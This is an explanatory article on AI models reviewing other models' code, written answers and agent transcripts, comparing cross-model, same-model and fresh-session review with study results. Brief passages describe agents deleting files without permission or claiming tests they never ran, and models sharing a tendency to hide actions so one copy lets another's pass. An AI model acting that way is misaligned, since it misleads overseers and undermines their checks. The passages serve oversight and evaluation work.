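# Using one AI model to review another's code and outputs

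## How one model reviews another, and how to tell whether it works

In AI code review, an AI model looks for faults in a piece of software. When another AI model wrote the software, that model is called the author model, and the one that looks for faults or decides whether to accept the work is called the reviewer model. Developers also use reviewer models to check written answers and the records that AI agents leave of their actions.

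*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic, wrote a program for a programming contest problem but took the wrong approach to counting. GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, read the problem and the program without running anything and replaced the algorithm with a different one. The revised program passed the benchmark's tests, which Claude's version had failed.

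In everyday software work, the reviewer more often comments and leaves the repair to others. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a routine-looking, one-line change to a live service. The review tool flagged it as critical because it would have broken authentication, the step that checks who a user is. The fault was fixed before the change went in, and the engineer said they would not have caught it alone.

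Review of this kind spread because reading code became slower than producing it. Anthropic reports that its code output per engineer tripled in a year and that human reviewers only skimmed many changes. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders...* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders. In the survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells an AI review tool and so has a commercial interest in the finding about review capacity. The 47% also covers quite different arrangements, since a model can reread its own work in the same conversation or start again with no memory of writing it. Most respondents (82%)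 said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged, though 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail.

Two years earlier, OpenAI had tested the idea by training a model called CriticGPT to write criticisms of ChatGPT's code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). On code with naturally occurring errors, paid raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The team also ran CriticGPT on answers that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person agreed and lowered the rating substantially 24% of the time. Second raters who had no critique lowered it substantially 6% of the time, though the comparison is slightly unfair because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. CriticGPT also invented bugs more often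 than people did. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, who built OpenAI's later reviewer, describe CriticGPT in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) as designed for simpler tasks and unsuited to practical deployment. CriticGPT's figures are dated, and later sections report current results.

### The steps of a review

The first step in setting up a review is deciding what the reviewer sees. The minimum is the work itself, which for a code change is the diff (the list of lines added and removed). Trębacz and colleagues note that a diff alone gives the fastest review but often doesn't show how the change interacts with the rest of the codebase. When they let GPT-5 read the whole codebase and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Running code lets a reviewer test a suspicion before reporting it. Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview* describes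 a service that takes this approach. Its reviewer agents work in an isolated cloud machine, and the service independently reproduces every finding it reports.

The reviewer may also see the request that the author model was answering. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, wrote two review prompts, one with only the work and one that also included the request. Both asked the reviewer to check for factual errors, internal inconsistencies, problems in a real environment, passages a reader could misunderstand, and omissions. Without the request, the reviewer can spot a crash or a contradiction, but it cannot tell that a well-written program sorts by date when the user wanted it to sort by price.

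The fullest version also gives the reviewer the whole conversation that produced the work, including the author model's plans and justifications. These can explain a line that looks odd, but they can also lead the reviewer to repeat the original mistake. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) therefore proposes exporting the finished work, discarding the conversation and starting the review in a new one.

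The output requested from the reviewer also varies. Song's prompts asked for a list of findings, each with a location, a description, a severity and a suggested correction. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the manual for the company's tool, describes several agents that each look for a different class of fault, followed by a step that checks their findings against what the code actually does. The tool attaches the surviving findings to particular lines and labels them as important, minor or older than the change. Xiang and colleagues asked for a complete final program, which could be the draft unchanged or a corrected version. A reviewer that returns a program can fix one that failed, but it can also do more harm by breaking one that worked, which the researchers call a regression.

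Anthropic's tool never blocks a change by itself, but a team can write a rule that blocks any change in which the tool finds an important bug. A developer can also tell the local version to apply its findings to the code before anyone has read them. In the LeadDev survey, as Kerner reports, 74% of respondents said a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This protects against false alarms but doesn't catch faults the tool missed. Respondents also disagreed about who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it; 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it.

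### What the reviewer reads, and who the reviewer is

Code is in some ways the easiest material to review, because a computer can run it. A written answer, such as a summary of a contract, can't be run, so the reviewer has to compare it with sources or with what it learned in training. A transcript records an AI agent's messages, reasoning and actions during a task. The reviewer reads it to check how the agent behaved, such as whether it deleted files it had no permission to touch or reported tests it never ran. An agent can do either and still produce good code, so Trębacz and colleagues treat code review as one of several safeguards, alongside monitoring a model's reasoning and actions.

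Reviews also differ in whether the reviewer has access to the conversation that produced the work. In same-session review, the author model checks its work in that conversation. In fresh-session review, the reviewer starts a new conversation without the earlier exchange. The reviewer can still be the same model. For example, Anthropic's local review command gives the job to a helper agent with its own context window (the text available to a model), so Claude can review Claude's code without rereading its own arguments.

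Cross-model review, in which a different model checks the work, is now an ordinary product feature. *codex-plugin-cc* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a plugin OpenAI released on 30 March 2026 that brings its Codex reviewer into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The reviewing model usually comes from another developer and has its own training run. The two models may still share mistakes (correlated errors), because their training data may overlap or for other reasons. An auditor may also choose a model with open weights, meaning published parameters that anyone can run on their own machines.

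These arrangements are hard to compare cleanly. A cross-model reviewer nearly always starts in a fresh session, so a study that compares it with same-session review changes both the model and the session. The reviewers usually differ in ability too, and sometimes in the information they get. Song discusses these problems in the experiment's own design and concedes that none of its comparisons isolates the effect of using a different model.

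### Scoring a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer either flags a change or passes it. Its catch rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of wrong changes that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that point to a real fault. Youden's J is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. It runs from −1 to 1, and a reviewer that flags at random scores 0.

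Take 1,000 changes, of which 50 are wrong. The reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones and flags 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound changes | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Precision is 30 out of 125, or 24%, and J is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. Roughly three flags in four are false, even though the reviewer wrongly flags only one sound change in ten, because sound changes outnumber wrong ones nineteen to one. If half of the 1,000 changes were wrong, the same reviewer would raise 300 true flags and 50 false ones. Precision would rise to 86%, and J would stay at 0.50. A precision figure therefore means little unless you also know what share of the changes were wrong. Accuracy is a worse measure, because this reviewer reaches the right verdict on 885 of the 1,000 original changes, while a reviewer that passed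 everything would be right on 950.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, a paper mostly by researchers at Meta, argue for J on these grounds and give a real example in which the choice of measure reverses the decision. They compared two AI judges on 1,000 items, of which 8.3% were violations. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and had a false-alarm rate of 15%, while the second caught 57% and had a false-alarm rate of 8%. The second judge scored higher on accuracy and precision, but the first scored higher on J, 0.61 to 0.49.

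Their deeper reason concerns comparisons between author models. If a share *x* of an author's work is faulty, a reviewer with catch rate *c* and false-alarm rate *f* will flag a share *cx* + *f*(1 − *x*) of it. The gap between two authors' flag rates is therefore the gap between their true fault rates multiplied by *c* − *f*, which is J. With the reviewer in the table, authors whose true fault rates are 5% and 10% would have flag rates of 12.5% and 15%, half the true difference.

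J treats a point of catch rate and a point of false-alarm rate as equally valuable, but a working developer may not. Trębacz and colleagues instead consider a comment worth posting if the chance that it is right, times what it would save, exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. At 24% precision, even if false alarms do no harm beyond the time spent checking them, catching a real fault has to save, on average, more than four times the effort of checking one flag. They chose to give up some catch rate for fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers bypass a noisy tool. Someone searching transcripts for sabotage could reasonably accept more false alarms to raise the catch rate.

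A reviewer that comments freely on a long file does not give a verdict on each correct line, so there is no natural total from which to compute a false-alarm rate. Studies of such reviewers tend to report precision and catch rate, or F1, the harmonic mean of the two. Companies often report looser measures. Trębacz and colleagues found that authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and Anthropic says engineers mark fewer than 1% of its tool's findings as incorrect. Both figures bear on precision, but the second is only weak evidence because engineers may ignore a comment without agreeing with it. Neither figure measures how many faults the reviewer missed.

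### Where the right answers come from

Computing a catch rate requires knowing where the errors are, and one way to know is to plant them. Song planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work, so the list of faults existed before any review started. The list left out genuine defects that were already in the work. When a reviewer found one of these, the scoring counted it as a false alarm, which pushed measured precision below the true figure. The automatic scoring could also err in the reviewer's favor by crediting a finding that named the right line but didn't identify the error on it.

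Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes models really make. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs their contractors inserted were more severe on average, and harder for people to find, than the ones human raters had already caught in ChatGPT's ordinary output. They had asked the contractors for bugs that an AI critic would miss at least one time in three. A critic's catch rate on such bugs may therefore be higher or lower than its rate on everyday code.

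Hidden tests remove the need to plant errors. Xiang and colleagues ran each final program against tests that neither the model that wrote it nor the reviewer could see, so the result didn't depend on anyone's judgment. But tests detect only the failures they check for, and the researchers acknowledge that theirs don't cover security, ease of maintenance or whether a change fits the rest of a codebase. A pass can also overstate what the reviewer contributed. In one case that counted as a fix, the reviewer had only removed formatting marks that prevented the grading software from reading the program.

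Human labels can cover what tests leave out, but they depend on human reviewers, whose limitations led people to try model review. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent around fifty minutes on each example and still caught far fewer inserted bugs than the models did. The contractors also agreed with one another less when they rated critiques without a description of a known bug. Trębacz and colleagues had a related problem with a test set of issues that people had already confirmed. If a reviewer given more time reports an issue that isn't in the set, a person has to check whether it is real.

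### Three views of the right check

People disagree about what should review a model's work. When Anthropic launched its review tool, InfoQ (2026) quoted a user who objected to Claude reviewing code that Claude had written: "This does not even meet minimum safety standard." The complaint reflects the view that a model from a different developer is the best check. Others think the reviewer's ability and a fresh context matter more than who trained it. Still others think the deciding check must come from outside the models, such as from tests or people.

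## The case for a reviewer from a different developer

A reviewer from a different developer may not share the mistakes that the author model acquired in training. Suppose the author model learned from outdated documentation that a payment service ignores repeated requests, so it writes code that resends a charge whenever the connection drops. The service no longer works that way, and some customers will pay twice. If the same model reviews the code, it will rely on the same wrong information and miss the error. A fresh session removes the conversation that produced the code, but not what the model learned in training. A model that another company trained on a different selection of text may have learned how the service really behaves. The same reasoning applies to coding habits, such as forgetting to handle an empty file.

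Some failures do repeat in this way. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) had models redo real changes from a production codebase and graded each attempt with the original fix's tests. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol kept leaving out the same instruction to users, even at its highest effort setting, but Claude Sonnet never left it out in 80 runs. On another change, no model from any developer passed. These are failures in writing code, though, and a model reviewing code may recognise a fault that it would have made itself.

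In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied checking directly, using questions with known answers instead of code. They tested 37 open-weight models on nine sets of problems, from contest mathematics and Sudoku to general knowledge. An author model answered each question, and a reviewer model judged the answer correct or incorrect. The researchers took the share of accepted answers that were right and subtracted the share of all the author model's answers that were right. A reviewer that accepts everything scores zero.

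Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model from a different family check them. The more two models' solutions resembled each other, the more wrong answers the reviewer accepted. Extra training in reasoning made the Qwen models more likely to accept their own wrong answers and more useful as checkers of other families' work.

Shared blind spots may not be the whole explanation. Lu and colleagues found that 96% of Qwen3 outputs and 73% of DeepSeek outputs already included self-checking, which left less for a second self-check to add. The study also counted Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, so a different family didn't always mean a different developer. Checking helped more in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where a reviewer needs much the same knowledge as the author. In the payment example, the second model helps only if it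 happens to have learned the fact.

### Separation of duties

Supporters also cite separation of duties, an old auditing rule that the person who starts a transaction can't also approve it, so that no one can put through a mistake or a fraud alone. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, which apply to US federal agencies, include it as "segregation of duties".

In *AI monocultures*, an August 2026 TechRadar article, Itamar Friedman applies the rule to code. He compares a company that writes and reviews its code with one model to a field planted with a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. He also compares self-review to proofreading your own essay, where you catch the typos but miss a weak argument. Friedman is chief executive of Qodo, which sells a code-review tool. Qodo makes the same case on its website in *Why Your AI Code Reviews Are Broken (And How to Fix Them)*.

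Xu and Ye (2026) argue for separate review in *The more AI writes the code, the more review needs independence*, written for CodeRabbit, the review-tool company that sponsored the LeadDev survey. They wrote it the day after SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, a coding tool whose reviewer by default uses the same model family that writes the code. They cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law that followed the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, and SOC 2, a standard that many business customers expect software suppliers to meet. They read SOC 2 as barring the author of a change from approving and deploying it without independent review. They also quote an engineering director whose security team disliked using one tool to both write and review code. They don't name the studies behind their figures on how badly models correct themselves.

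*Scaling sameness*, from Gradient Institute, a research institute that doesn't sell a review tool, also warns that similar models can agree because they share a weakness. A vote among them may then look most reassuring when they are all wrong.

The auditing rule supports only part of the case. It requires an auditor with different interests from the accountant's, but the two may well have had the same training. The rule is useful largely because it stops people from hiding errors when they would gain by it. A model reviewing its own code has no financial stake in hiding errors, so for ordinary bugs the case depends on differences in training. The rule is more relevant to concerns about the author model's conduct. If training has given a model a tendency to hide certain actions, another copy could have the same tendency and let those actions pass. A separately trained model is less likely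 to have it, but still could.

Friedman concedes that a different vendor "won't automatically solve the problem" if the underlying models share training data or architectural assumptions. A company could even buy its coding and review tools from different vendors and end up with the same model in both.

### What a second reviewer can add

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis described a related idea, N-version programming, in a 1978 paper. Separate teams write the same program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and compares their results. A mistake in one version then does little harm unless other versions share it. *N-Fold inspection* (1990) applied the idea to reviewing by having several independent teams inspect one requirements document. Song presents cross-model review as an extension of N-version programming to finding defects.

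A second reviewer adds more when it misses different faults from the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 60% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 36% of faults (0.6 × 0.6), so the pair catches 64%, compared with 40% for either reviewer alone. If they miss exactly the same faults, the pair still catches only 40%.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out what happens between these extremes. Some faults are harder to find than others, so they gave each fault its own chance of escaping. Let *a* be the chance that reviewer A misses a given fault. If A reviews twice, the fault survives both reviews with probability *a*². Averaged over all faults,

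average of *a*² = (average of *a*)² + variance of *a*.

The variance can't be negative, so a repeated review never does better than independence predicts, and it does worse whenever faults differ in difficulty. For two different reviewers, with *b* as the second one's chance of missing the fault,

average of *ab* = (average of *a*) × (average of *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b*.

The covariance is positive when both reviewers tend to struggle with the same faults, and negative when the faults that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

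Suppose reviewer A has a 30% chance of missing each fault in one half of the set and a 90% chance of missing each fault in the other half. A's overall miss rate is 60%, as before, but two reviews by A miss 45% of faults, the average of 9% and 81%. If reviewer B has the opposite strengths, each fault escapes both reviewers with probability 0.3 × 0.9, so the pair misses 27% of faults, less than the 36% expected if their misses were independent.

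Littlewood and colleagues proved that if using method A twice would leave as many faults as using method B twice, using each once leaves fewer, unless A and B are equally likely to miss each fault. This isn't guaranteed when one reviewer is stronger. If reviewer A has a 20% chance of missing each fault and reviewer B has an 80% chance, two reviews by A leave 4% of the faults on average, while one by each leaves 16%. A team that already has the best available model may therefore do better by running it twice.

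Littlewood and colleagues tried the model on data from a laboratory study of railway-signalling programs with 16 planted faults. In the study, 27 students checked the programs by reading code and 36 by running tests. On average, the readers missed 42.6% of the faults and the testers 48.3%. From the results for each fault, the researchers calculated that two readers would miss 24.4%, two testers 30.6%, and one of each 18.9%. If the two methods' misses had been independent, the mixed pair would have missed 20.6%.

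However, reading code and running it are very different activities, and two language models that both read code may differ much less. Experiments with N-version programming found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe clear evidence that using separate versions improves reliability, but no agreement on how much.

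### Evidence from everyday use

GitHub (2026) offers cross-model review in Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent, through a feature called Rubber Duck. A GPT model reviews Claude's work, and since May 2026 Claude has also reviewed work by GPT models. In an earlier test, GitHub had GPT-5.4 review Claude Sonnet 4.6's plans and code on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of large programming problems from open-source projects. Adding the reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet's score and the score of Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model. In one case, the reviewer pointed out that a new job scheduler would start and immediately exit without running any jobs.

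GitHub reported no run in which another Claude session did the reviewing. The improvement may come from GPT-5.4's separate training, but it may also come from having any review at all, or from GPT-5.4 being more capable than Sonnet. GitHub puts the absolute gain at a modest 3.8% on problems that spanned at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps.

A log that paddo kept in September and October 2026 looks more striking. Claude reviewed each change first, then a second model (Codex, Grok or Gemini) reviewed it, and Claude checked the second model's findings against the code. In 29 of 51 such reviews, the second model found a serious bug. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out. Another let one user read a different user's files.

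The count covers 51 reviews, some of them of the same change. The 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes, and one large change accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. Developers sometimes added code between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs were not in the code Claude reviewed. Claude's reviews also ran at medium effort, and about a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

Even a cleaner log would not answer the main question, because it has no comparison group. A second review by the same model will usually find a few faults that the first missed. If a second Claude session had found serious bugs in only five of the 51 cases, the argument for cross-model review would be strong, but if it had found them in 25, using a different developer's model would have added little.

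### An experiment with a comparison group

Song's experiment, published in October 2026, includes that comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 30 pieces of work (ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks) and planted the 150 errors. Song then tested ten ways of reviewing the work, running each three times on every piece, for 900 sessions.

Four of the ten used Claude and six used outside models. The strongest outside model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper, lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song later excluded 30 Claude sessions of uncertain origin and 14 outside sessions that had failed. The table gives the average results for the remaining sessions, in percent.

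| Reviewer | What it saw | Precision | Catch rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Work and request | 28.6 | 38.4 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Work only | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work only | 29.2 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| Claude, fresh session | Work only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Claude, same session | Whole conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work only | 34.2 | 23.9 | 27.0 |
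| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work and request | 30.6 | 24.9 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work and request | 35.1 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude, fresh session | Work and request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Claude, same session, second pass | Whole conversation | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

As single reviewers, the outside models showed no clear advantage. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, but its lead over a fresh Claude session that saw only the work was not statistically significant. Only Claude's second pass in the same conversation differed significantly from that fresh session, and it did worse.

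Pairs of reviews gave better support for the view. One fresh-session review by Claude and one review by GPT-5.4, both without the request, together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two fresh-session reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%), a difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22). When Song combined the repeated runs in other ways, every mixed pair found more errors (44.7% to 56.7%) than any Claude pair (30.0% to 42.7%), but these combinations reuse the same runs, so they aren't separate confirmations.

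The two models in the mixed pair still tended to miss the same errors. Of the 150 errors, Claude's review found 56 and GPT-5.4's found 64. If their finds had been independent, they would have had about 56 × 64 ÷ 150 = 24 in common, and the pair would have found 56 + 64 − 24 = 96. They actually had 35 in common, so the pair found only 85 and missed 65. Even so, GPT-5.4 found 29 errors that Claude missed, and Claude found 21 that GPT-5.4 missed.

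GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Its single review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews found together. To show that combining different models helps, the mixed pair has to beat two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 pieces without a failed session, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. That is a gain of 4.1 percentage points, with an interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so there may be no real gain.

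A different developer's model didn't help when it was weak. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower F1 than a fresh Claude session in both of its versions, and a lower catch rate. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the mixed pair's total only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

The results also depended on the kind of work. On the tutorials, each of the six outside reviews had a higher F1 than any of the four Claude reviews. On code, the fresh Claude session that saw only the work had the highest F1, at 40.7%, while GPT-5.4 reached 37.2% when it saw the request and 29.8% when it didn't. With the request, GPT-5.4 caught slightly more of the errors in code than Claude did (40.0% against 36.7%), but its precision was lower (35.6% against 46.9%). Song suggests that Claude may understand its own way of writing code better than an outsider does, but this is a guess, because the study had only ten pieces of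 each kind and no significance tests.

Models trained separately also have different gaps in knowledge. Of the outside models' 1,995 false alarms, Song attributed 187 (9.4%) to what the reviewer had or hadn't learned in training. In 136 of those, the reviewer reported that a feature or tool in Claude's work didn't exist. A developer who trusted such a report might remove something that worked. Song sorted the false alarms by keyword and didn't validate the result, so the 9.4% is approximate.

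Several weaknesses could have changed the main result. One author model wrote everything, so the result might have been different with another. GPT-5.4 also ran inside a coding agent that could read files, and Song has no record of which folder it worked in. None of its findings mentions the answer files, but that doesn't prove it had no access to them.

The Claude records are harder to trust than the others. The session that ran Claude's reviews copied them into files without keeping the raw output, so nobody can check the copies against it. In the 30 excluded sessions, most of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. Among the remaining Claude results, three runs with the same instructions found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison used the run that found 56.

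The automatic matcher may have undercounted the errors Claude found, which would exaggerate the benefit of adding GPT-5.4. The work and the error descriptions were all in Korean, and the matcher gave credit for shared keywords. In the first run, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, while most of the other reviews were in Korean. Song didn't check the matches by hand.

Song looked for the same pattern in two other datasets. In a small fact-checking study of 12 news articles, Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 86.0% of the known errors, compared with 76.7% for GPT-5.4 alone, but the pair's figure pools six reviews and GPT-5.4's only three. In ReaLMistake, a public collection of model judgments on 900 AI answers, replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by Claude 3 Opus raised the catch rate by 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. The models in that collection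 date from early 2024 and judged whole answers instead of locating errors, so the result is weak evidence about current code review. Two reviews by Claude 3 Opus did about as well as the mixed pair, so it is again unclear whether the second model's training or its ability makes the difference.

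## The case that ability and a fresh start matter more

If the apparent benefit of using a different developer's model comes mostly from that model's greater ability, a team should pick the strongest reviewer it can afford, start it in a clean session and care little about who trained it. A weaker model from another developer would then be a poor choice, and it could do harm if it were allowed to change the code.

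### Claude and GPT-5.5 reviewing each other

In July 2026, Xiang and colleagues tested two models as both authors and reviewers of code. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which ran in OpenAI's Codex tool, wrote Python programs for 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from recent programming contests. Both models then reviewed both sets of drafts. The reviewer saw only the problem and the draft, couldn't run any code, and had to return a complete program.

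| Author | Reviewer | Correct programs | Fixed | Broken | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 106 (91.4%) | – | – | $0.226 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 | $0.389 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 96 (82.8%) | 3 | 13 | $0.382 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 83 (71.6%) | – | – | $0.190 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 (84.5%) | 21 | 6 | $0.312 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 104 (89.7%) | 26 | 5 | $0.443 |

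GPT-5.5 got 33 problems wrong without review. Claude's review fixed 26 of them and broke five programs that had worked, a net gain of 21. But GPT-5.5 gained 15 by reviewing its own drafts, so most of the improvement didn't need a model from another developer. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed three programs and broke 13.

After correction for multiple comparisons, reviews by either model significantly improved GPT-5.5's drafts, while GPT-5.5's reviews made Claude's drafts worse, an effect that was barely significant (adjusted p = 0.046). Claude was also significantly better than GPT-5.5 at reviewing Claude's drafts. But the results didn't differ significantly between Claude reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts and GPT-5.5 reviewing Claude's (adjusted p = 0.144), so the study doesn't establish that a team using both models gets better programs when Claude reviews than when Claude writes.

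The counts also give a rough test of whether using a different developer's model as the reviewer helps in itself. Each model reviewed its own drafts once and the other model's drafts once, so pooling the results largely cancels out the difference in ability. The two cross-model arrangements produced 96 + 104 = 200 correct programs out of 232, and the two same-model arrangements produced 106 + 98 = 204. A benefit from separate training should have made the first total larger. However, this is only one pair of models, and Claude's drafts contained only ten failures for the other model to fix.

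### Reviewing a program or rewriting it

Because the reviewer returned a whole program, the study measured its skill at solving the problem as well as at finding faults. A reviewer that ignored the draft and started again would score about as well as it does alone. Claude's scores fit this pattern, at 89.7% when reviewing GPT-5.5 and 91.4% alone. Claude alone failed only ten problems, so it must have solved at least 23 of the 33 that GPT-5.5 failed. It could therefore have produced most of its 26 fixes without reading the drafts.

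GPT-5.5 evidently used the drafts. It had failed at least 23 problems that Claude solved, so if it had started again, it would probably have broken about that many of Claude's programs instead of 13. A lucky second attempt doesn't explain the gain from its self-review either, because writing new programs would, on average, leave its score at 71.6%. Some of the fixes to its own drafts may still be as trivial as removing formatting marks, since Xiang and colleagues didn't count such cases.

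For a team that can choose which model writes the code, the best option in this study was to have Claude write the program without a review. That cost about half as much as having Claude review GPT-5.5's draft, and slightly more of the programs were correct. Even GPT-5.5's self-review cost more per problem than Claude working alone, although it took less time (68 seconds against 86). Review makes more sense when the team can't choose the author, or when the strongest model is too expensive to use for all the writing.

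Claude may have gained nothing from reviewing itself because it had already checked its work. It spent an average of 86 seconds on a draft, while GPT-5.5 spent 39. Lu and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for the Qwen3 models, whose answers usually included self-checking before any reviewer saw them. Xiang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Theo Olausson and colleagues that also suggests ability matters. With GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama, the largest gains came when a stronger model repaired a weaker one's code.

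The harm done by GPT-5.5 is harder to generalise from. In one case, Claude had a working method for finding medians in a moving window. GPT-5.5 replaced it with one that used a different data structure, and the new program failed. Xiang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 tends to start over when it is unsure, while Claude makes small repairs. But they didn't count rewrites, and their table of cases attributes their example of Claude's careful repairs to GPT-5.5 reviewing itself.

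Xiang and colleagues propose reducing such harm by asking the reviewer to decide first whether the draft needs changing. They also expect a reviewer that can run tests to do better. Their contest problems each fit in one file, so the results provide little evidence about changes to a large codebase. Both developers have also released newer models since then.

### How much a fresh session helps

Every reviewer in that study started fresh, so the study can't show how much the fresh start contributed. Song tried to measure this in *Cross-Context Review*, the earlier study that supplied the Claude results for the cross-model experiment.

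A fresh session would probably help for several reasons. A model that reviews its work in the original conversation also rereads its own plans and justifications, which may anchor it to its first answer. That conversation can exceed 50,000 tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes), compared with about 5,000 for the finished work, and models become less reliable as their input grows. Song also cites research by Ken Tsui, in which 14 open-source models could correct errors presented as someone else's but often failed to correct the same errors in their own output, with an average "blind spot" rate of 64.5%.

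A fresh review might also help simply because it is a second look, so Song included a second review in the original conversation, where Claude could see its first one. The table shows the average F1, in percent, for each of the three runs.

| Claude's review | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| Fresh session, work and request | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 |
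| Same session, first review | 25.7 | 28.6 | Excluded |
| Same session, second review | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 |

In the first version of the paper, Song tested only run 1, in which the fresh session that saw only the work beat all three alternatives, and wrongly stated that the same ranking held in every run. In the revised version, Song excluded the same-session run with unreliable records and averaged the rest. The fresh session still significantly beat a second review in the same session (adjusted p = 0.004), but its advantages over a single same-session review (p = 0.26) and a fresh review that included the request (p = 0.057) were no longer significant.

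The revision depends heavily on excluding one run, whose F1 was only 19.4%. With that run included, the fresh session would have had a significant advantage over all three alternatives. Song was right to exclude it, but only two runs of the most common kind of self-review remain, and they are not good evidence that a fresh session is better.

The surviving result is also complicated by language, because Claude wrote the same-session reviews in Korean and the fresh ones in English. Claude may reason better in English, which would have favored the fresh sessions, but the Korean keyword matching could have lowered their scores. The second review may also have avoided repeating what the first had reported, in which case its low score would understate what the two found together. Song didn't track individual errors from one review to the next.

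Song's own paper is an informal example of what fresh sessions can find. One session reviewed the draft without seeing the conversation that produced it and found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that didn't match the tables. A later session checked the references and found invented or incorrect author names in seven of 15 entries, which the earlier review had missed. The first released version still contained a claim about Tsui's results that doesn't appear in Tsui's paper.

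Taken together, this supports opening a new session for a second review. It doesn't show that a single review has to happen in one.

### Stronger models and more of the code

A clean context can still contain a lot of information. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that may have got past review because reviewers saw too little. In March 2026 the company changed Claude Code to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of the bug, the tool also cleared the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices.

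The change passed several human and automated reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff. Even after users complained, the company took more than a week to find the cause, an interaction between three parts of its software. It then reran its review tool on the faulty change. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code repositories, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

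This fits the view that ability and information can matter even without a change of developer. But it is only one bug, and Anthropic chose it because it already knew about it. The company didn't say how many times it ran each model or how many false alarms the models raised, and it didn't report trying another developer's model. GPT-5.5 or Gemini might have found the bug from the same files, or even in March with less information.

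The example also qualifies Song's result, in which adding the request seemed to make a fresh review slightly worse. A reviewer may do best with plenty of the surrounding code but without the author model's arguments. Neither study tested that combination against the alternatives.

### Anthropic's all-Claude process

Anthropic relies on this approach for its own products. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes how the team reviews a codebase where Claude now writes about 90% of the code. The team wants most changes to need at most one person, who may be the person who requested the change, without an increase in incidents or reverted changes.

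Before anyone proposes a change, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context. The proposed change then goes through required automated tests and a review in which several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the process ranks the remaining findings by severity. A separate security review follows. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes one that looks for places where an attacker could supply input and then verifies what it finds. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the change.

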